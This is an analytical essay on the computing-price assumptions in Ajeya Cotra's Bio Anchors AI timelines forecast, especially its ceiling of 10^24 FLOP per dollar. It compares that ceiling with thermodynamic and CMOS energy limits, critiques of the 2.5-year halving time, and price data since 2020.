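# The ceiling on computing power per dollar in the Bio Anchors forecast, and the physical limits behind it

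## How Bio Anchors turns computing prices into dates

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually shortened to Bio Anchors, forecasts when artificial intelligence could transform the world economy. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then works out the year in which somebody could pay for it. The second step needs a forecast of computing prices up to 2100. Cotra assumes that prices fall at a steady rate until one dollar buys 10^24 arithmetic operations, and then stop falling.

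Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work among other causes. The foundation had asked for the report, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra worked on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, by her account in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. She posted it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In the post, she asked people not to share the charts on social media, because the conclusions did not represent the foundation's view and might contain errors. She described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

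A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Here, FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures speed. The amounts are so large that the argument compares them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so a model needing 10^26 FLOP would take three orders of magnitude more computation. FLOP per dollar is how much computation one dollar buys, counting both running costs and the price of the hardware spread over its working life. Astral Codex Ten puts the 2020 figure at about 10^17. Cotra uses the same number but calls it optimistic, in a footnote, even for a well-optimised training run of that year.

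Transformative AI, the "TAI" of the title, is AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra narrows this to a single trained model that developers could then run in many copies. The model should speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary from 2022, notes that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to reach transformative AI. A date for such a model can therefore serve as a soft upper bound on the date for transformative AI by any route.

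### Six estimates of the training requirement

Nobody knows how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra starts from the human brain, a working example of general intelligence, and asks how much computation went into producing it. The question has several defensible answers, which she calls anchors. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

Two anchors are direct counts of computation. For the lifetime anchor, a brain performs perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thinks this is far too low because machine learning systems need much more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, amounts to about a hundred lifetimes of reading. She therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies about 10^16 seconds since the first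 neurons by some 10^21 animals alive at any moment and 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal, roughly what a nematode's nervous system might perform, to get 10^41 FLOP.

The three neural-network anchors, which carry most of the weight, take a longer route. They begin with a model that runs on about ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. (A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person handles in one second.) Networks of the 2020 type and that size would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation for training is then

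training FLOP = F × H × K × N^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of parameters. The last part, K × N^α, is the number of data points the model must see; Cotra takes α to be about 0.8, so data needs grow a little more slowly than model size. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once. Running a company might take years.

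Cotra gives the example of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes the model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, has 3 × 10^9 parameters, and needs an hour of play for each data point. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that is $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

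For a transformative model, H is the largest source of uncertainty, and Cotra thinks it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several years. The argument for long horizons is that such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a human. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it may need feedback on the same timescale. But shorter horizons may be enough, because human trainers can reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, models can build long reasoning from short steps, and some skills learned on tasks lasting minutes may carry over to tasks lasting days. Cotra splits the range into three bands, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and treats each as a separate anchor.

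The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but cuts the parameter count to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, and engineers might do something similar. The anchor implies that the video-game model would have cost between two and three million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, which Cotra counts as evidence against the anchor.

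| Anchor | What it measures | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 (10^24 before adjustment) | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
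| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide probability distribution. Cotra reduces the probability of low values, arguing that if 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP were enough, some well-funded company would already have trained the model and made a fortune. She rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and applies a reduction above that which shrinks as values approach 10^27. This raises the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28.

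The weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough, in which case Cotra assumes no transformative AI before 2100. She defends keeping this share small by pointing to AlphaStar, whose whole training run used, by her estimate, less computation than one second of evolution.

Published summaries differ on the neural-network figures. Astral Codex Ten gives 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 for the short, medium and long horizons, with the report's weights. Epoch AI gives 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, with weights of 15%, 30% and 20%. The table follows the report itself. The largest discrepancy, two orders of magnitude, is in the short-horizon anchor and could move that anchor's date by a decade or more.

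### What a developer could afford

Computing prices enter at this point. For any given year, a transformative model is affordable if

dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ training requirement with 2020 algorithms

The three factors on the left multiply, so a tenfold improvement in any one of them has the same effect. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the forecast's hardware side, explains that Cotra models each factor as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a maximum. For FLOP per dollar, the doubling time is 2.5 years and the maximum is the 10^24 ceiling.

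The spending forecast covers only the final training run, not experiments or salaries. AlphaStar, the most expensive published run when Cotra was writing, had cost about $1 million. She expected a rapid scale-up to $1 billion by 2025, then a doubling every two years. She caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumes will grow by 3% a year. Her precedents are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which took about 0.5% of American GDP for four years, and she reasons that AI would be worth more to whoever paid for it. One per cent of American GDP was a little over $200 billion in 2020. With the assumed growth, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s, at around $400 billion.

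Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes her reasons. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Nobody could optimise directly for a transformative model, because none existed, and progress on one might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

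She assumes a halving every two to three years for most anchors, with a limit on the total gain that *Transformative AI and Compute* reports as one to five orders of magnitude. The figures in her text range from a halving every 3.5 years and a limit of two orders of magnitude for the human lifetime anchor to a halving every two years and a limit of five for the evolution anchor, with more room for improvement where the starting point is more wasteful.

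For 2025, the forecast assumes spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Five years of better algorithms make that equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement of 3 × 10^34. By 2050, spending has reached roughly $500 billion, a dollar buys about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and algorithmic progress has reached its thousandfold limit for that anchor. Multiplying the three gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, well above the requirement.

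Over those 25 years, each of the three factors contributes between two and three orders of magnitude. After the mid-2050s, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, and algorithmic gains are more or less exhausted for every anchor, so almost all further growth in affordable computation has to come from cheaper hardware.

### The resulting dates

Cotra's probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the amount of computation affordable in that year. Epoch AI lists the results as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the probability reaching 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Because the forecast assigns a 10% probability to requirements beyond all the anchors, the curve could not exceed 90% however far prices fell.

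Cotra rounded these results to a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036, which roughly matched her overall view at the time. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, the summary through which many non-specialists learned of the report, gives slightly different numbers: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Its median is three years later than Cotra's unrounded one, a minor difference for a forecast whose 10% and 50% marks are two decades apart.

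All of the spread in that forecast comes from uncertainty about the training requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress each enter as a single number for every year, so uncertainty about them doesn't affect the final curve. Including it would put more probability on both very early and very late dates. The objection is sound, and it matters more because Cotra had studied these inputs least. *Transformative AI and Compute* says the hardware forecast is, by her own admission, probably the least informed part of the model, while the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes says it is algorithms, on which she had "done very little research". Cotra wrote that the affordability forecasts as a group were "much more tentative and unstable than my hypothesis distributions", and she supplied a spreadsheet in which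 readers could enter their own numbers.

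## How the ceiling on FLOP per dollar was set

Cotra chose the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar by judgment rather than deriving it from a law of physics. The chip improvements she could foresee would leave FLOP per dollar almost five orders of magnitude below that ceiling.

The price forecast combines the ceiling with a price halving time of 2.5 years and a 2025 figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is the 2020 figure after two doublings. The logistic curve through these values is

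FLOP per dollar in year t = C / (1 + (C/P − 1) × 2^(−(t − 2025)/2.5))

where P is the 2025 figure and C is the ceiling. In 2025 the power of two equals 1 and the formula gives P. For decades after that, the second term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the curve is almost the same as plain doubling. That term halves every 2.5 years, and once it is far below 1 the result is close to C.

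The ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 figure. That is a little over 21 doublings, or 53 years, so steady doubling would reach the ceiling of 10^24 in 2078. The logistic curve is halfway to the ceiling then, and reaches 90% of it in 2086 and 99% in about 2095.

| Year | FLOP per dollar with the ceiling | FLOP per dollar with plain doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
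| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| 2070 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 2078 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| 2100 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^26 |

### Where the number came from

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is seven orders of magnitude above the 2020 value of 10^17, but summaries of the report usually give the increase as six. *Transformative AI and Compute*, by the engineer Lennart Heim, gives that figure, and so does Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which specifies that it is relative to 2020. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI developers use for training.) The summaries may be counting from 2025, where the curve starts, because the increase from there is 6.4 orders of magnitude, which rounds to six.

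The main justification Heim reports is that six orders of magnitude is half of what computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. This implies a past gain of twelve orders of magnitude in 60 years, or a factor of ten every five years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) finds that rate since the 1940s for instructions per second per dollar, an older measure of performance. But for floating-point operations, it finds a factor of ten only every 7.7 years, or about eight orders of magnitude in 60 years. On that measure, the ceiling allows about three quarters of the historical gain to happen again, so it is less cautious than "half" suggests.

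In an appendix, Cotra also estimated how much silicon chips could still improve. According to Heim's summary, five separate improvements could together cut the price of computing power 144-fold over about 20 years.

| Improvement | Factor | How it lowers the price of computation |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | Continues Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years |
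| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | Makes moving data cheaper and uses less precise arithmetic |
| Longer product cycles | 2 | Manufacturers spread research costs over more years of sales |
| Slower obsolescence | 2 | Buyers spread the purchase price over more years of use |
| Scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 | Reduces the cost of the chip relative to the electricity it uses |

The five factors do multiply to 144 (3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2). Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes passages of the report that split the sixfold gain from chip design into a factor of 2 from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic and a factor of 3 from cheaper communication. Cotra put communication at 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, and expected chips with more localised memory to bring that cost closer to the cost of arithmetic. The factor of 3 looks slightly generous.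 If the other 20–30% is all arithmetic, making the two costs equal would reduce the total by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.5.

Two of the savings also depend on chip progress slowing down. Manufacturers can sell a design for longer, and buyers can keep their chips for longer, only if the next design is not much better. In Cotra's picture, chips therefore get better first, then get cheaper as designs stabilise.

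A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, which fits the forecast reasonably well up to 2040. But it raises FLOP per dollar only from 10^17 to about 1.4 × 10^19, and the ceiling is 70,000 times higher than that.

Cotra expected some of the further progress to come from improvements to silicon that nobody had yet thought of, and some from a different kind of hardware. She singled out optical computing, which several companies were already developing, and mentioned three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing as more distant possibilities. Hadshar quotes her as writing that she "would bet that effective FLOP per dollar will eventually move past the plateau", perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The ceiling depends on that bet, and the reasons that Hadshar and Heim report include no calculation that gives 10^24 rather than 10^22 or 10^26.

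Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must give off, is not among those reasons either. Cotra left room for progress beyond the limit by including reversible computing among the possibilities. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so the limit does not apply to it.

Cotra had little confidence in the hardware forecast, partly because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own detailed forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. The forecast seemed solid to her until about 2040 and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that. The ceiling has no visible effect on the curve until about 2070. In a May 2021 interview that *Transformative AI and Compute* quotes, she said she would be "very excited" for someone to work out where, when and why hardware progress will "tap out".

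### The choice of 2.5 years

When Cotra was writing, the price of computing had been falling more slowly than her forecast assumes. She put the doubling time of FLOP per dollar at three to four years between 2008 and 2018, compared with one to two years under Moore's law until the mid-2000s. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found a similar rate for GPUs up to 2017. Theoretical peak performance per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every three to five years, and scores per dollar on the Passmark benchmark doubled every 3.7 years.

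Cotra chose a rate between the old trend and the new one. She gave three reasons, which Matthew Barnett quotes and disputes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

The recent slowdown was a reason to expect a slow rate, since recent data is usually a better guide than old data and the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. Barnett agrees, and would give this argument much more weight. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so that each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. Growth in the performance of the world's top supercomputers had slowed as well.

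Cotra argued, however, that the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware. She did not think it made sense to project ten slow years over a period several times as long. Barnett finds this argument weak because he finds it hard to imagine that engineers, after a decade of slowdown, will suddenly find a new paradigm that allows much quicker progress in the medium term. His objection is strongest for the first decades of the forecast, because a long record of recoveries is a reason to expect another at some point before 2100, but Cotra's curve uses the faster rate from the start.

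Cotra's remaining reason was based on one product, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. A technical adviser had told her that it was substantially more powerful than the V100 it replaced, which suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. Barnett calls this point "particularly weak", and he is right. Cotra later estimated that the A100 offered two to three times the performance per dollar of a chip released two to three years earlier, which is compatible with a doubling time of anywhere from a little over one year to three years.

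Barnett expects prices to halve every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. He gives about a 20% chance that progress will robustly speed up over the next 20 years and hold that pace for another 30, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic. At a halving time of 3.5 years, the 21 doublings would take 74 years. The curve would be halfway to the ceiling in 2099, so the ceiling would hardly affect prices this century.

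Some replies to Barnett were about what to measure. One commenter pointed out that the relevant price is that of large AI training runs, which benefit from specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic. The price of computing in general could halve every 3.5 years while the price of AI training fell faster, at least for a decade or so. Heim added that supercomputer rankings and specification sheets are poor proxies because the connections between chips often limit a training run, as the research group EleutherAI had said of its model GPT-NeoX-20B.

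These are good reasons to expect faster progress in the 2020s. AI Impacts' peak-performance figures, for example, cover only single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, so they exclude any gain from switching to lower precision. But such gains happen only once, and Cotra described the sixfold improvement from specialised chips as "one-time". Adding it to a trend of doubling every 3.5 years would cut the average doubling time to under two years over the first decade, but only to about three years over half a century.

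Another commenter on Barnett's post, who works in the chip industry, argued that rising factory costs are a problem for any long extrapolation. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080, close to when Cotra's curve nears its ceiling. If rising factory spending has been driving the fall in computing prices, prices would fall far more slowly once that spending could grow only as fast as the economy. The commenter estimated that the doubling time for FLOP per dollar could lengthen from 3.5 years to around 20.

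The reply was that newer factories also produce far more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly stable. This resolves the concern for now, but a factory cannot be scaled down indefinitely without losing much of its efficiency. The date of the crossing point also depends on how fast factory costs grow. The same commenter cites a McKinsey estimate that they rose by 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, and at that rate the crossing point would fall after 2100.

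Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, were closer to Barnett. From the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, Hadshar infers that prices would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Part of the gap comes from the question, which asked about the retail price of widely used processors and so left out savings specific to machine learning. The superforecasters were also less confident that technologies such as optical computing would bring prices down in the longer run. Their answers are weak evidence because only about 30 superforecasters responded, and one team reported that five of its eight members had used faulty data. Many of that team's forecasts for future prices were higher than the prices already available to buyers.

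### Prices since 2020

Cotra's starting price soon turned out to be too high. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar lists three reasons. The A100 was two to three times better value than the V100, which Cotra had used as her reference. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, which was about $1 an hour. And developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed, up from a third. Together these corrections would raise the figure by a factor of 6 to 13.5, and Cotra raised it by a factor of 9.5.

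If the ceiling stays at 10^24, the higher starting point leaves only 18 doublings, and plain doubling reaches it in 2070 instead of 2078. Even Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was too low, since Hadshar's comparison implies that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already higher in 2023.

The halving time has held up better. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, found that FLOP per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, which matches Cotra's assumption. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions of Bio Anchors and a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten uses his comparison and concludes that Cotra was "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar, which she assumed would grow by the equivalent of 32% a year. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of AI chips also reports that the cost of computation keeps falling.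 Barnett had expected newer data to show a halving time even longer than 3.5 years because of the GPU shortage, but so far that has not happened.

Five years is a short test, however, because a 2.5-year halving time multiplies FLOP per dollar by 4 over that period and a 3.5-year halving time by 2.7. That difference is much smaller than the correction Cotra had to make to her starting price. Prices since 2020 favour her rate for the near term, but they are still too far from 10^24 FLOP per dollar to be evidence about the ceiling.

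## How the ceiling compares with physical limits

Chips use electricity, which costs money, so the minimum energy per operation limits FLOP per dollar however cheap the chips become. With electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, thermodynamics allows about 10^27 FLOP per dollar, a thousand times Cotra's ceiling. CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, probably allows no more than about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar, a sixth of the ceiling.

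### Landauer's limit in dollars

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means they receive heat of at least

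E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961. The physicist David Wolpert notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* that this formula covers only a simple case, with two equally likely states and a single heat bath. In the general version, the minimum energy depends on how much the entropy drops.

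Cooling the chip does not reduce the minimum total energy needed for an erasure. At 3 kelvin, an erasure gives off a hundredth of the heat it would in a room at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into the room, so the total energy is the same.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts erasures to FLOP by counting the bits lost in one 8-bit operation. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so at least eight bits are lost. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude less.

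The conversion to dollars is this report's calculation, not Forethought's. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, about what American industrial customers paid in 2023, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, that is enough energy for 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure assumes ten erasures per operation, which is optimistic because real arithmetic circuits discard many intermediate results. With a thousand erasures, it would be about 10^25 FLOP per dollar, still ten times the ceiling. Cotra's ceiling is therefore compatible with thermodynamics, and reaching it would not require reversible computing.

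### What CMOS allows

Ordinary transistors use far more energy per switch than Landauer's limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the figure for modern chips at 10^3 to 10^6 times the limit. Each switch charges and discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, and the circuit loses nearly all of that energy as heat. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a paper on chips for robots, treats this switching energy as a more realistic baseline than Landauer's limit.

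The most detailed estimate of how far this could fall comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT. They add up two costs for each 4-bit operation:

energy per FLOP = (heat per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They assume that each switch charges one wire, so the number of wires equals the number of switches.

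| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, to store bits reliably |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier of about 300 transistors with a tenth of them active, up to a full design with control logic |
| Capacitance of wires | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | From a tenfold improvement to today's value |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing between transistor gates |
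| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Slightly below today's 0.7 V, down to the lowest practical level |

At the midpoint of each range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP. Ho and colleagues repeatedly draw random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

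The estimates of the physical limits leave out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. Leakage once looked like a serious problem. At the leakage rates of older transistors, the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, would waste about 520 watts. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s would cut that to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage could matter again at very low voltages, which is one reason the estimates don't consider voltages below 0.1 volts.

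Multiplier circuits grow with the square of the number of bits, so the same limit for 16-bit arithmetic is sixteen times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold in their summary. GPU energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, so CMOS would reach its limit in the early 2040s.

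### Electricity prices, precision and the cost of chips

Ho and colleagues point out that their limit restricts how much computation a fixed budget can buy, but they do not give a figure in dollars. The same conversion as before gives 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar for 4-bit operations at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Other prices and precisions change the result considerably:

| Electricity price per kWh | CMOS, 4-bit | CMOS, 8-bit | CMOS, 16-bit | Landauer's limit, 8-bit |
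|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| $0.03 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| $0.10 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| $0.20 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 5.4 × 10^26 |

Cotra expected AI developers to move to 8-bit arithmetic, so the 8-bit column is the closest match to her unit. In that column, CMOS reaches 10^24 operations per dollar only if electricity costs less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour. For 4-bit operations, 1.7 cents would be low enough.

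The CMOS estimate is uncertain. If its distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 14% chance that 4-bit CMOS could reach the ceiling at $0.10, and a 2–3% chance that 8-bit CMOS could.

All of these figures exclude the cost of hardware. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If electricity stayed at one eleventh of the total cost, every figure in the table would be eleven times lower, and 4-bit CMOS would give 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per dollar with electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

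That split could easily change, because the price of an H100 includes a large markup. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the AI safety institute MIRI, the Sandia National Laboratories engineer said that buying a computer cost about as much as powering it over its lifetime. With an even split, the figures would only halve. But cooling and power conversion also take up to a third of a data centre's electricity, by the figures in Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), and *Photons = Tokens* reports that GPU clusters reach only 45–55% of their theoretical speed.

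The ceiling also implies enormous energy use. Cotra's forecast allows about $2 trillion for one training run by 2100. At the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that would buy 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Even at the 4-bit CMOS limit on energy efficiency, the run would use nearly as much energy as the whole world did in 2021.

### A limit based on transistor size

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* looks at transistor size instead of energy use. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain about 95% of the variation in speed. It then extends the trends in both until they reach a limit.

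In most of the model's runs, transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. A silicon atom is about 0.4 nanometres across. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors in each, until the cores become too simple to work well. The median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. GPU performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

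Epoch AI adds that at constant prices, with chips in use for three years, this would mean 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, but that figure is wrong because the calculation never divides by the chip's price. A chip running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second for three years (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) performs 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in total. Dividing by price gives 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per dollar for a $1,000 chip and 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 for a $30,000 chip. The incorrect figure would put the end of present technology within one or two orders of magnitude of Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. Even at the faster speed, a chip would have to cost about ten cents to reach that ceiling.

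The corrected figures are somewhat too low for AI because the model leaves out the specialised units that AI chips use for low-precision arithmetic. With these units, the H100 already performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Still, the $1,000 figure is close to the 1.4 × 10^19 that Cotra expected from foreseeable improvements to silicon, and both are several orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

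### Ways past the CMOS limit

The transistor-size model also leaves out three-dimensional chips, which stack transistors in layers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. Stacking could make computation cheaper by packing more transistors into each chip and shortening the wires between them. It does not reduce the energy each transistor uses, so it would lower hardware costs more than electricity costs.

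New devices could lower the energy used per operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that they will be necessary because efficiency gains are flattening as chips approach a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10^13 operations per joule. That cannot be a floor for low-precision arithmetic, because Sharma lists Nvidia's R200, from its 2026 Rubin generation, at 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule. This is a "sparse" rate, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Ho and colleagues' limit is nearly 200 times the R200's rate.

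Reversible computing could also, in principle, go beyond Landauer's limit. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run the step backwards. The computer performs the calculation, copies the answer, then reverses every step, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them. A related technique, adiabatic switching, raises and lowers voltages gradually so the circuit recovers most of its energy. Ho and colleagues exclude both from their estimate.

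Wolpert doubts that reversible computing escapes the limit for any computer used more than once. He argues that returning the machine to its starting state would require erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, which would lose the savings. DeBenedictis says that many respected scientists consider reversible computing feasible but challenging, and he describes running the calculation backwards. This answers much of Wolpert's objection, since only the inputs and the copied answers still need erasing, and in a training run these are tiny compared with the number of operations. Running the calculation backwards takes extra time and memory.

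Reversible computing still needs a lot of engineering work. In 2014 DeBenedictis did not know of anyone with funding for research on it, and he did not expect wide use by 2030. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated superconducting circuits that combine reversible and irreversible steps. Their circuits perform NAND, a logic operation from which engineers can build any digital circuit. The theoretical minimum energy for their version is 0.347 kT, and the designs typically used 10 to 100 times as much. That would still be far less than present chips use. But Ho and colleagues' range for an ideal CMOS switch starts at only ten times Landauer's limit, so it is much less clear that the new gates would use less energy than the best possible transistors, especially after counting the energy needed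 for refrigeration.

### Reasons progress could stop sooner

Wires are the main reason to expect chips to fall short of Ho and colleagues' estimate. DeBenedictis said in 2014 that wires accounted for 75–90% of the energy chips used. A logic operation, including its wires, took about 50,000 kT at the time, and he expected a plateau around 10,000 kT before a new approach brought another fivefold gain by 2030. At 300 switches per 4-bit FLOP, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, 10,000 kT gives 8 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Electricity alone would limit computation at that efficiency to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP per dollar. The R200's listed efficiency is within a factor of about three of the plateau, so the next few generations of chips should show whether the plateau is real.

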